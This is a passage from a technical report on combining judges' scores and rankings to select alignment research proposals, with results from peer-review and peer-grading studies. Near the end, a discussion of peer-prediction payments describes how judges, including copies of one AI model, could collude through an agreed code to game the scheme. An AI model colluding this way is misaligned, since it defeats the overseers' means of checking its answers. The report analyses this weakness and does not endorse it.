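| Batch size k | Judges | Factor c | Lowest typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 4.0 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.6 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.4 | 0.68 |

The factor cannot fall below 1, so most of the gain comes early. The formula also assumes that a judge ranks ten proposals as carefully as two, which is doubtful for long technical documents. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) cites psychological research that recommends that people compare no more than seven options.

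The bounds in this section assume that all judges are trying to assess proposals on the same quality scale and that their errors are independent. The first assumption fails if the panel is divided into two schools. If the judges share a bias, their errors are not independent, and the 0.29 would measure only the distance from what a very large panel of similar judges would conclude.

### Getting most of the order right

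A funder may not need accurate scores if the order is mostly right. Caragiannis and colleagues analyse this easier target for students who rank one another's exam papers. They first assume that students rank without mistakes, and they score the papers with a Borda count. Errors then come only from which papers happen to be batched together.

They prove that the count orders all but roughly 1/k of the pairs correctly, provided that no two students have more than one paper in common. Each paper is compared with k(k − 1) others. A paper that stands ten percentage points above another in the true order should rank above about 0.1 × k(k − 1) more papers than the other does, while luck in the draw shifts the count by order k. Luck is therefore likely to reverse only pairs whose positions differ by less than about 1/k of the list. The result doesn't depend on the number of papers, because adding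 papers adds close and distant pairs in the same proportion. When students' batches overlap more, the proven bound on the share of errors rises to order 1/√k.

The constants in the proof are again poor, so it guarantees nothing until k reaches about 50. In simulations with about 1,000 papers and random batches, the count ordered 83% of pairs correctly with batches of three, 92% with six and 96% with twelve, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy with batches of three fell to 73% when the batches overlapped so that groups of three students all read the same three papers.

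Another simulated design had 143 separate groups of seven papers, with no comparisons between groups, and the Borda count still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. A method that relied only on chains of comparisons, and guessed where there were none, ordered 66% correctly. The Borda count can do this because Caragiannis and colleagues put papers into groups at random, so a paper that beats all six rivals in its group is probably good overall. Random allocation can therefore make up for missing comparisons between groups, assuming the groups are about equally strong. An organiser who sorts proposals by subject can't rely on random allocation to justify that assumption.

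Real judges make mistakes, and *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2016) measures some of them. The team gave each of 136 students six made-up exam papers whose correct order was known. Only 46% of the students put the best paper first. In simulated classes of 10,000 with these error rates and batches of six, the Borda count ordered 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 92% for perfect students. For pairs that included a paper from the true top tenth, it ordered 87% correctly. In another simulation, where students' accuracy varied more smoothly, it ordered 84% of all pairs correctly.

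Caragiannis and colleagues also searched a broad class of rules that use only the ranks each paper received. Borda is the best rule when students make no mistakes. With the measured error rates, the best rule beat Borda by only about half a percentage point, so the choice of formula mattered much less than the quality of the judging. The 80% figure is probably optimistic for alignment proposals, because the team built the exam papers so that the better of any two was at least as good on every question. Two alignment proposals will often have different strengths, and judges may disagree about which matters more.

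### Which pairs to compare

Organisers often can't assign batches purely at random because judges differ in expertise or have conflicts of interest. Shah and colleagues work out how this affects error in pairwise comparisons by fixing the number of comparisons, N, and changing which pairs judges see. Total squared error is of order n²/N when judges compare every pair of the n proposals equally often. The order is the same for a star, in which judges compare one proposal with each of the others, and for an expander, a sparse graph in which every group of proposals has many links to the rest. Random graphs are usually expanders.

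Total squared error is much larger for two other shapes, the path and the barbell, where it is at least of order n³/N. In a path, judges compare the first proposal with the second, the second with the third and so on, and errors build up along the chain. In a barbell, judges make every possible comparison within each of two groups, but only one compared pair links the groups.

The fuller form of Hajek and colleagues' bound puts numbers on this for 100 proposals of equal quality:

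| Pairs that judges compare | Lowest typical error, relative to comparing every pair |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 |
| Each proposal with six others, at random | 1.1 |
| One proposal with all the others (star) | 1.4 |
| Two groups of 50 joined by one pair (barbell) | 3.7 |
| Neighbours in a chain (path) | 5.8 |

The barbell is the realistic danger for alignment. If judges compare each of its 2,451 pairs once, the relative standing of two fields depends on a single judgment. The random design uses only 300 distinct pairs, compared with 4,950 in the complete design, and does nearly as well. Shah and colleagues recommend such sparse expanders when judgments are scarce.

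Shah and colleagues also tested five designs on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, where 140 workers per task compared the areas of circles, people's ages in photographs or distances between cities. Estimates from groups of five workers were generally most accurate when the design covered every pair and least accurate for the path. They warn that this ranking of the designs could change where the model describes people's judgments badly.

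An organiser may care most about one gap, such as that between the last proposal funded and the first rejected. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the error in that gap to the effective resistance between the two proposals, plus a term for the connectivity of the whole graph. Effective resistance treats each comparison as a one-ohm resistor. A direct comparison gives a resistance of 1 ohm, and a route through a third proposal gives 2 ohms. Two separate indirect routes of this kind together give 1 ohm, so they are worth about as much as one direct comparison.

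A low average error can also hide one badly overrated proposal, which might then win the funding. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proves that the largest error on any single item scales as one over the square root of the spectral gap, apart from logarithmic factors and the spread of true scores. The graph must be sufficiently connected but needs no regular pattern.

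They illustrate it with votes from LMArena, a website where people compare AI chatbots' answers. They started with random comparisons among 30 models, then added votes either within fixed groups of three or between randomly chosen pairs. At the largest budget, each model had 110 comparisons under both schemes. The spectral gap was about 8 with the fixed groups and 95 with the random pairs, and the random pairs gave scores closer to those fitted on votes held back for checking. For a funder, sending another judge a batch that others have already ranked is a poor use of that judge's time.

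### Spending later judgments on the leaders

A funder with money for ten proposals does not need to know whether the eightieth is better than the eighty-first. Adaptive designs use early results to direct judges' later readings to proposals near the funding line.

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) compares fixed and adaptive designs for ranking proposals by win rate, the chance that a proposal beats a randomly chosen rival. A fixed design must give every proposal enough comparisons to resolve the narrow gap at the funding line. An adaptive design can stop asking about a proposal once it is clearly above or below the line. If 100 proposals have evenly spaced win rates and ten will be funded, the adaptive design needs about a thirtieth as many comparisons, leaving aside logarithmic factors. If the ten winners are all equally good and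 the ninety losers all equally bad, it saves no comparisons, because every proposal is equally far from the line.

These figures are for finding exactly the ten best proposals. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, also study a looser target, a set that is very likely to be nearly the best. This target suits a funder who would accept the eleventh-best proposal in place of the tenth.

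The savings do not always appear in practice. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports almost no difference in accuracy between an adaptive method and counting wins, with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. The adaptive method was so conservative that it left many pairs unresolved. However, the test measured average error over all items, while adaptive designs help mainly in finding the top items. A stronger objection is that adaptive designs are hard to run in parallel, because each question depends on earlier answers. This makes them impractical when human judges need a day per proposal.

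Working in two rounds avoids most of the waiting. In the example with 100 proposals and 3,000 readings in batches of three, an organiser could use 1,000 readings on all the proposals and the other 2,000 on the leading twenty. The lowest typical error for those twenty would be about 0.15, roughly half the 0.29 from spreading the readings evenly.

Yang and Ma prove that the guarantee for the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit holds even if an adversary picks the later pairs after seeing earlier results, as long as the first round was well connected and the new judgments are fresh and independent. The organiser should therefore make the first round broad and fit both rounds together.

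No fit can recover a proposal that misses the second round. The first round in this example has a typical error of at least 0.5, so a proposal whose true score is half a unit above the cutoff would be eliminated about 16% of the time.

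## Theory and simulation: which judge biases can be corrected

Analysts can often correct for a judge's harshness, because a harsh judge disagrees with others about proposals they have all read. A bias that the judges share causes no such disagreement, so correcting it requires information that ordinary scores and rankings don't contain.

### Finding the harsh judge

Suppose proposals A, B, C and D have true qualities of 7, 6, 5 and 4. Three judges score two proposals each and make no errors apart from their harshness:

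| Judge | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points harsh | 4 | 3 | | |
| Two points lenient | | | 7 | 6 |
| Neutral | | 6 | 5 | |
| Average | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

The averages put C and D first and A last. The best proposal comes last because only the harsh judge read it.

The three judges' rankings are A > B, C > D and B > C. Only the correct order, A > B > C > D, fits all three. A model can also recover this order from the scores by estimating each judge's harshness along with each proposal's quality. The harsh judge gave B a 3 and the neutral judge gave it a 6, so their scales differ by 3 points. The lenient judge gave C 2 points more than the neutral judge did. Adding 3 to the harsh judge's scores and subtracting 2 from the lenient judge's gives estimates of 7, 6, 5 and 4 for A, B, C and D. The model has to use one judge as its reference, and if that judge were actually one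 point too harsh, all four estimates would be one point too low but in the same order.

Both methods fail without the neutral judge. The remaining scores are 4 and 3 for A and B, and 7 and 6 for C and D. A harsh judge and a lenient one could have produced these scores, but so could two neutral judges if C and D were much better than A and B. The rankings A > B and C > D don't determine the full order either, since six orders of the four proposals agree with both.

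Judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Suppose one judge puts A one point above B, and another puts E two points above B. E looks better than A, but if the second judge exaggerates every difference threefold, A is better. The analyst cannot tell which is better from these scores, because the judges have only B in common. If they had a second proposal in common, the analyst could tell by comparing the gaps the two judges leave between the same pair.

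Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, turn this into a general condition. In their model, each judge's score is the item's quality multiplied by one number, with a second number added, and both numbers are specific to the judge. The analyst starts with each judge as a separate group and merges any two groups that have scored at least two of the same items. If the scores contain no noise, the analyst can recover the relative sizes of all the quality gaps if and only if the merging ends with one group that covers every item. If the merging stops early, the organiser can ask a judge in one group to score two items from another.

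Such corrections look very effective in simulations. Tan and colleagues simulated a conference with 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers, each scoring five papers on a personal scale with a little noise. Averaging the raw scores identified 39% of the best 100 papers, and their correction identified 80%. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) also reports a large drop in simulated error, even when nobody knows the reviewers' scales in advance.

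The gain was far smaller on real data. Tan and colleagues used peer grades from a computer science course at the University of Hamburg to pick the better half of the submissions for one homework assignment, treating the teaching assistants' grades as the truth. Averaging was right for 80.9% of its picks, and their best method was right for 82.2%. Three other corrections did slightly worse than averaging.

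### What rankings throw away

Unlike rankings, scores can show whether a batch was strong or weak, but only if the judges use similar scales. Many researchers have concluded that when the scales are unknown, the ranking is the only useful information in the scores.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that a method using judges' scores can do better than one using only their rankings, even if the judges' scales are arbitrary, provided that each judge would give a better proposal a higher score. In the simplest case, a coin toss decides which of two judges scores which of two proposals. Each judge sees only one proposal and so can't rank them, which means a method based on rankings can only guess which is better.

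Suppose the proposals are worth 7 and 6, and one judge is neutral while the other is 3 points harsh. If the neutral judge gets the better proposal, the scores are 7 and 3, and the better proposal leads by 4. If the harsh judge gets it, the scores are 4 and 6, and the better proposal trails by 2. Choosing the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing, but the gap is larger when the choice is right.

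This always happens. Adding the better proposal's leads under the two assignments cancels the difference in harshness and leaves the amount by which each judge prefers the better proposal, which is positive for both. So if the better proposal trails under one assignment, it leads by more under the other. Wang and Shah exploit this by choosing the higher-scored proposal with a probability that rises with the gap, for example

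probability = (1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap).

A gap of 4 gives 90% and a gap of 2 gives 83%. The rule is right 90% of the time under the first assignment and 17% under the second, an average of 53%. The rule has to be random, because any fixed rule does no better than a coin toss for some judges' scales. Wang and Shah extend the method to longer lists, where it uses scores to decide between neighbours whose order the rankings leave open. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, the extended method is more likely to get the whole list right than any method that uses only rankings.

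The result settles a question of principle but is of little practical use to a funder. The main proofs assume that judges never misperceive quality, although an extension allows for noise. The gain shrinks as the list grows, because the method only swaps neighbouring items. Because the method guards against every possible scale, it is also less accurate than trusting the scores when judges are well calibrated. In one simulation with two perfectly calibrated judges, it picked the better item a little over 60% of the time, when choosing the item with the higher score would always have been right. A funder would also have to explain to applicants why rerunning the method on the same scores could produce a different winner.

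A recent argument for rankings is instead that they take less time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, November 2026) simulated a conference where authors read short summaries of one another's papers, and the best-placed papers then get full reviews. The simulation assumes that scoring one summary takes 15 minutes, while sorting ten takes an hour, or six minutes each. The time needed for 20 sorted readings of a paper therefore allows only eight scores. When both methods were given the same total time, the conference accepted 81% of the papers that belonged in the top quarter with sorting, and 76% with scoring. When both were given the same number of readings, scoring did slightly better, at 83%.

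So the case for sorting depends on the reading times, which Arbuzov and colleagues assumed and did not measure. Harshness contributes little to that case, since adding a realistic amount lowered scoring's performance by only one percentage point. The time saving would also mostly disappear for full alignment proposals. If a proposal takes three hours to read, the few minutes spent choosing a score or a rank hardly matter.

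### Asking for both

When reading takes up most of a judge's time, an organiser can ask for both scores and a ranking without adding much work. A ranking helps even if every judge uses the same scale, because scores are coarse. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers gave tied scores to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they had read, according to an analysis cited in *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

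Liu and colleagues use each reviewer's ranking to break these ties, replacing whole-number scores with decimals that respect the ranking. In their illustration, one paper has scores of 6, 7 and 7 and another has 7, 6 and 7, so both average 6.67. Using the rankings changes the averages to 6.39 and 6.71. On reviews from ICLR 2017, another machine-learning conference, the method made about 30% fewer ordering errors than the best alternative they tried. The method is designed to recover the scores each reviewer would have given on a finer scale, so a harsh reviewer's 4 might become 4.3 but not 7. It therefore leaves harshness and shared bias in place.

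The Mallows–Binomial model, by Pearce and Erosheva, fits one set of true qualities to both scores and rankings. A proposal's quality determines the likely range of its scores, and the order of the qualities serves as the central ranking of a Mallows model. Pearce and Erosheva applied it to a grant panel in which six judges scored all 18 proposals and each ranked a top six. Liu and colleagues point out that the method requires every judge to read every proposal, which rules it out for most of the panels considered here. The model also assumes that a judge's scores and ranking are independent given the true qualities. In practice both come from the same reading, so a judge who misunderstood a proposal will get both wrong.

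Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, tested a simpler combination on 6,538 simulated papers. They sort the papers into tiers using the reviewers' rankings, order each tier by average score, and then move the average scores halfway towards values that fit this order. The typical error in the resulting scores depended on how much the reviewers differed in harshness:

| Simulated harshness | Average scores only | Scores and rankings |
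|---|---|---|
| None | 0.589 | 0.614 |
| Up to 2 points either way | 0.850 | 0.752 |
| Up to 3 points either way | 1.077 | 0.888 |

Wang and Shi compare their method with raw averages, not with scores corrected for harshness, so the table doesn't show that rankings are necessary. The simulation also draws each reviewer's ranking from the papers' true qualities, separately from that reviewer's initial scores. The ranking is therefore a second opinion, which a real reviewer who has read each paper once cannot provide. Even with this advantage, rankings slightly increased the error when no reviewer was harsh.

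### How much harshness is there to correct?

How much all these corrections help depends on how large harshness is compared with the noise in a single judgment, which includes personal taste and carelessness. In one common simulation setting, quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, harshness 1 and noise 0.5. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) uses this setting to compare ways of choosing the best third of proposals, and finds that raw averages do much worse than scores corrected for harshness.

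In this simulated setting, the variance of harshness (its standard deviation squared) is four times that of noise. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that noise had the larger variance in the NeurIPS 2014 scores, at 1.27 compared with 0.24 for harshness. If every judge's exact harshness were known, subtracting it would reduce the typical error of an average score by 55% in the simulation but by only 8% at NeurIPS.

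No oracle exists, and estimating harshness introduces errors of its own. A judge who has scored three proposals low may be harsh, or may have drawn three weak proposals, or may simply have disliked them. If each judge scores k randomly chosen proposals, subtracting the estimated harshness in full can beat plain averaging only when

variance of harshness > variance of noise / (k − 1).

In the simulated setting, two proposals per judge are enough for a full correction to reduce error. With the NeurIPS figures, each judge has to score at least seven. The average NeurIPS reviewer scored about four, and at that number a full correction would increase the typical error by about 6%. This may be why such corrections have a poor reputation among organisers. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who said that the organisers tried normalising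 reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

Goldberg and colleagues also say that statistical models of reviewers' errors have often performed badly in practice, and suggest that real judges' scales are more complicated than the models allow. Both explanations could be true. For example, a judge might be harsh only about theoretical work, and a single number for that judge's harshness would then be wrong for every proposal.

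Partial correction avoids most of the damage from small batches. Cortes and Lawrence assume that reviewers' offsets follow a normal distribution and estimate its variance from all the scores together. A reviewer who gives four low scores then gets a small adjustment, while one who gives forty gets nearly the full correction. If the variances used are right, this does at least as well on average as ignoring harshness, although with the NeurIPS figures it cannot gain more than the oracle's 8%.

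Using only rankings fully corrects for how generous or harsh a judge is overall, because a ranking does not depend on the judge's general level. It therefore loses accuracy in small batches, as other full corrections do, and it also discards the size of the gaps between proposals. If judges of alignment proposals resembled NeurIPS reviewers and read only three or four proposals each, averaging their scores could well be more accurate than pooling their rankings.

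We don't know whether the judges do resemble NeurIPS reviewers, and how much judges differ in harshness depends heavily on the task. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted the same kind of model to ratings of the quality of conference reviews. The variance of harshness was about 0.45 times the variance of quality for most kinds of rater and 0.78 times for the papers' authors, compared with 0.19 times for reviewers scoring papers at NeurIPS 2014. To estimate these variances from the panel's own data and then decide how strongly to correct, an organiser needs to collect scores as well as rankings.

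### When every judge rewards polish

Suppose all the judges are equally impressed by fluent prose and neat diagrams. If q is a proposal's true quality and p is the credit it gets for polish, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[(q_A + p_A) − (q_B + p_B)])).

Quality and polish appear only as a sum, so a fit to the judges' choices recovers q + p and cannot separate the two.

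Suppose A is really 1 unit better than B, but judges give B 1.5 units more for polish. They then prefer B 62% of the time. After 100 independent comparisons, the fit will typically put B ahead by about 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.9. After 10,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54, although B is really 1 unit behind.

How many pairs in a whole list end up in the wrong order depends on how much proposals vary in polish. If polish and quality are unrelated and normally distributed, and polish has half the variance of quality, even an infinitely large panel would put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

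Arbuzov and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on their simulated conference, using today's system of three full reviews per paper. They set the variance of presentation to half that of quality and let presentation influence every reviewer. The share of accepted papers that a second set of reviewers would also accept rose from 50% to 56%, which an organiser who measured success by agreement between panels would have seen as an improvement. But the acceptance rate for papers whose true quality was between the top 3% and the top 10% fell from 75% to 66%.

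Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some inconsistency may even be desirable when judges will make mistakes anyway, because it stops the same type of paper from losing every time.

One remedy is to remove the cue before anyone judges. Arbuzov and colleagues propose having an AI system rewrite every paper as a summary with the same four parts, which its authors then check. In their simulation this almost eliminates the effect of presentation, but only because they assume that none of it carries over into the summaries. Another remedy is to have someone rate polish separately and subtract its effect from the pooled scores. That works if polish is unrelated to quality, but if careful thinkers also tend to write clearly, it penalises them for doing so. The rankings alone don't show how strong that connection is.

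Either remedy also requires the organiser to know what the bias is. A proposal's polish is easy to handle because people can see it, but a false assumption that nearly everyone in the field accepts is much harder to remove from a summary or rate on a scale.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Most biases are only partly shared, and a standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of a panel. Suppose each judge's error has variance v and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

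v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent judges it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, the size of an independent panel that would be just as accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation r of 0.3 count as 10 / 3.7, or 2.7, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/r, which is 3.3.

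| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Arbuzov and colleagues show how shared error can weaken a design that relies on many quick judgments. Their main simulation gives each paper 20 readers with independent errors. In another run, readers of the same paper share part of their error, with the shared and independent parts set so that three full reviews are as accurate as before. The correlation between readers' errors is then about 0.33, and the 20 readers are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. The share of papers from the 3–10% band that the conference accepts falls from 95.5% to 81.5%, compared with 74% under the present system. The NeurIPS data they used to set the noise fit both versions equally well.

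Under this formula, variety among judges matters more than their number. Suppose copies of one AI model make errors that correlate at 0.6, while the errors of two unrelated models correlate at 0.1. Ten copies of one model then count as 1.6 independent judges, but two unrelated models count as 1.8. These correlations are invented, but researchers have measured real ones for AI judges on questions with known answers.

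Estimating r requires known answers because r describes the judges' errors, which their scores alone don't reveal. An organiser who wants error bars that allow for shared bias therefore has to take r from a similar task or assume a value. Standard Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce programs calculate error bars as if r were zero.

### Asking judges to predict one another

If a few judges can recognize a shared bias, they may also know that most of the others can't. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to use that knowledge. In their "surprisingly popular" method, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

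Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, explain the surprisingly popular method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but most people think so. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if it were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. The 60% who say yes believe it is the capital, so they predict 90% yes. The other 40% know it isn't, so they predict 60%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% yes, which leaves 22% for "no". Since 40% say no, that answer is more popular than predicted, and the method correctly selects it.

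With more than two possible answers, the method gives each answer x a corrected vote,

V(x) = f(x) × Σ g(y|x) / g(x|y),

where f(x) is the share of people who choose x, g(y|x) is the share that those people predict for answer y, and the sum runs over all answers y, including x itself. For Philadelphia, "yes" gets 0.6 × (1 + 0.1/0.6) = 0.7 and "no" gets 0.4 × (1 + 0.6/0.1) = 2.8. Prelec and colleagues proved that the true answer gets the highest corrected vote as the crowd grows without limit, even if most of the crowd is wrong. The proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs, reason correctly and answer honestly. It also assumes that those who choose an answer think it more likely to be true than those who choose a different one do.

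Rankings are harder, because even five items have 120 possible orders and nobody can predict a percentage for each. Hosseini and colleagues asked people to predict only the most common order, and applied the correction to one pair of items at a time. They recruited 720 people online to rank sets of four countries by population, films by box-office takings or paintings by auction price. The individual rankings and the predictions were each about as inaccurate as random guesses, but combining them gave an order much closer to the truth, and closer than the orders from the Borda count and other standard voting rules. But the team first had to tune two numbers that turn a predicted order into probabilities, using questions whose answers it knew.

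Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) then tested partial rankings in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*. They gave 432 people sets of five items from lists of 36 on the same three subjects. The more accurate version of their method corrects the order within each set, then combines the corrected sets into one list. It again beat the standard voting rules, most clearly on painting prices, where expertise matters most. Asking people only for their top two, and the two they expected others to name, worked about as well as asking for full rankings.

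Two features of the experiment made the task easier than ranking alignment proposals. The team used the true order to build sets of items spaced six places apart, so nobody had to compare items close together in the order. Each set also had 16 respondents for each way of asking the question, because the correction needs many people to judge the same items. The number of respondents per set that Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan prove to be enough grows with the number of possible orders, which is 6 for three items and 3.6 million for ten. An organiser with few judges would normally spread them across different batches to keep the comparison graph well connected, but this method needs many judges on the same batch.

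The theory for partial rankings is also weaker evidence about shared bias than it seems. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan describe their participants with two Mallows models, one for a minority of experts, under 20% of the total, and one for everybody else. Both models are centred on the true order, and the non-experts are only noisier. Most people in such a crowd still lean towards the right answer on every pair, so ordinary voting would also find the true order with enough votes. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) develops the theory for the same kind of crowd. A model of a majority that shares a mistaken theory would need to be centred on a different order.

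Whether the method corrects such a majority depends on how much agreement its members expect. Suppose 70 of 100 judges prefer a polished alignment proposal with a hidden flaw to its rival, and the other 30 see the flaw and expect 70% of judges to miss it. If the majority think their choice is obvious and expect 90% to agree, the average prediction across all judges is 84%. The polished proposal's actual support of 70% is lower than predicted, so the method correctly picks the rival. If the majority think the choice is close and expect only 60% to agree, the average prediction is 63%. Actual support is then higher than predicted, and the method picks the flawed proposal.

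Long-running disputes cause a different problem. If everyone in the field knows that 70% of researchers favour experimental work over conceptual work, everyone predicts 70%, and the method has no surprising result on which to base a verdict. It also fails when no judge has noticed the flaw. Still, predictions take little extra effort once a judge has read the proposals, and the organiser has reason to look more closely when a ranking differs sharply from what its own supporters expected.

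### Rewarding judges without an answer key

Peer prediction uses similar information to assess or pay the judges themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, propose it for AI systems whose answers people can't check. They illustrate it with a puzzle from a 1982 US college admissions test: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The answer is four, but most people say three, and even the test's setters got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, while those who say three won't expect anyone to say four. So if Alice can predict Bob's answer and Bob can't predict hers, Alice is probably better informed.

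This test works only if Alice and Bob are both honest, start from the same beliefs and reason well. Paying people based on the test also encourages cheating. If Alice earns money for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict, she can predict him carefully and answer the question itself at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider a different payment. A third party, Carol, reads Alice's answer and then predicts Bob's, and Alice earns more the more her answer improves Carol's prediction. A random answer wouldn't help Carol, so Alice has a reason to report what she knows.

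Alice then has no reason to report something that only she knows, because it won't help Carol predict Bob. This is a serious gap for alignment proposals, since the most valuable judge may be the only one who has spotted a fatal flaw. Shared bias would also remain. If Bob favors polished proposals, a report from Alice that reflects polish helps Carol predict him, and Alice gets paid for it.

The three could also collude by agreeing on a code that makes their answers easy to predict. Qiu and colleagues suggest guarding against both collusion and withheld information by using a large and varied group of judges, where nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something. They regard this as a rule of thumb, not a solution. It would give little protection to a panel of copies of one AI model, because the copies know much the same things and could probably settle on a code without discussing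 it.

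## Tests against known grades: peer grading in online and university courses

Teaching staff can grade the same coursework that students grade for one another, so researchers can pool the students' judgments in several ways and see which result comes closest to the staff grades. A course otherwise resembles a contest for alignment proposals, since each student reads a few pieces out of many, and students differ in harshness, care and understanding.

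Staff grades only approximate true quality, because staff also make mistakes and disagree. Grading coursework is also easier than judging alignment proposals. A lecturer who sets an exercise on sorting algorithms, for example, knows what a correct answer looks like and can give the graders a sample solution. A pooling method that fails on coursework is therefore unlikely to work on alignment proposals, but one that succeeds on coursework might still fail on the proposals.

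### One online course, two yardsticks

Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, analysed 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a Stanford human–computer interaction course on Coursera. About 7,200 students submitted nearly 14,000 pieces of design work. For each assignment, a student graded five pieces and received grades from four classmates. The final grade was the median of those four.

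Each student graded five pieces, including one that staff had also graded, but the course didn't tell students this. There were only a few such pieces per assignment, so each collected about 160 peer grades. Piech and colleagues could draw four of those grades at random, calculate the final grade they would have produced, compare it with a reference grade, and repeat this thousands of times.

Their basic model estimates a bias (harshness with the sign reversed) and a reliability for each grader, and pulls the biases towards zero because each is estimated from only four or five grades. A second version carries over some of a student's bias from one assignment to the next, because biases on consecutive assignments had a correlation of 0.33. A third assumes that students who do well on their own work are more reliable graders.

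The third version did best. It reduced the typical error from 7.95 to 5.30 percentage points in the first run of the course and from 6.43 to 4.73 in the second. These are reductions of 33% and 26%, although the paper gives the second as 31%. A simpler version that estimated only biases achieved about 95% of the improvement. Adding a separate reliability for each grader lowered the error in the first run only from 5.42 to 5.40. Even on artificial data generated by the model, separate reliabilities made a notable difference only when each student graded more than ten pieces.

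All these errors measure distance from the students' own consensus. Piech and colleagues took the average of the 160 or so peer grades as the true grade because they thought it differed from the staff grade mainly where the marking rubric was ambiguous. Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013), in *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*, studied the same two runs but used the staff grades, which covered 99 pieces. The choice of yardstick changes the picture considerably:

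| Pooled grade | Compared with | Within 10 points, first run | Within 10 points, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of four students | Student consensus | 81% | 88% |
| Best model, four students | Student consensus | 95% | 97% |
| Median of five students | Staff grade | 57% | 66% |

Some of the gap between the first and last rows comes from noise in the staff grades. In a third run, three staff members graded each of 50 pieces, and all three came within 10% of the assigned grade for only 42% of the pieces. But students also made errors in common. Piech and colleagues noticed that students tended to grade weak work too high and strong work too low.

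More graders helped only slightly. In Kulkarni and colleagues' simulations, the pooled grade fell within 10% of the staff grade about 60% of the time with five graders, 64% with eleven, and about 68% with 101. If students' errors had been independent, pooling 101 grades would have canceled nearly all of them. The remaining disagreement must come mostly from errors that students shared and from the staff grades.

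Kulkarni and colleagues also looked for a better way to combine five peer grades. They sorted the grades from lowest to highest and fitted the weights that best predicted the staff grade. The weighted grade was within 5% of the staff grade 35.8% of the time, compared with 35% for the median. Ordinary averages did slightly worse than the median.

### Project reports, posters and teaching assistants

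In 2013 Nihar Shah and colleagues argued for having students in online courses rank work instead of scoring it. Raman and Joachims tested the same idea in a university course with about 170 students, nine teaching assistants and 44 project groups. In the course, 148 students wrote 996 reviews of the posters, and 153 students wrote 586 reviews of the final reports. Reviewers gave scores out of ten, but the ranking methods used only the order of each reviewer's scores.

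The reports are the better test because the instructor and the head teaching assistant, who each graded half of them, did not see the students' reviews. For the posters, a teaching assistant set the final grade after reading the students' reviews, which made the grade more likely to agree with them.

Most methods ordered 20% to 30% of pairs differently from the final grades, while guessing would get 50% wrong. The error bars were wide because there were only 44 projects. The ranking methods did about as well as those that used the scores, and some versions of the Mallows model did better on the reports than Piech and colleagues' model. Simply averaging the scores also did surprisingly well.

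An error of 20–30% seems less bad given how often the teaching assistants disagreed with one another. They disagreed on 34% of pairs of reports and 48% of pairs of posters, close to the 50% expected by chance for the posters. The students' pooled order predicted a teaching assistant's grades about as well as another assistant's grades did on the reports, and much better on the posters.

Each assistant graded only some of the projects, so a harsh assistant's projects all ranked lower. Group members also took turns presenting their posters, so two assistants at the same poster might have heard different students. Such differences largely averaged out in the student reviews, which numbered about 24 per poster.

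Few alignment proposals would get 24 reviews, or even the roughly 13 that each report received. Accuracy fell gradually as Raman and Joachims discarded reviews, so an organiser with three readers per proposal should expect an error rate above 20–30%.

Raman and Joachims also tested whether fitted reliabilities could identify careless graders. They added ten fake graders, whose random scores had the same average and spread as the real scores, and checked how many were among the twenty graders with the lowest reliabilities. The Mallows-based methods caught all ten on the posters, where each student had graded about seven. On the reports, where each student had graded about four, they caught 70–80% of the fake graders.

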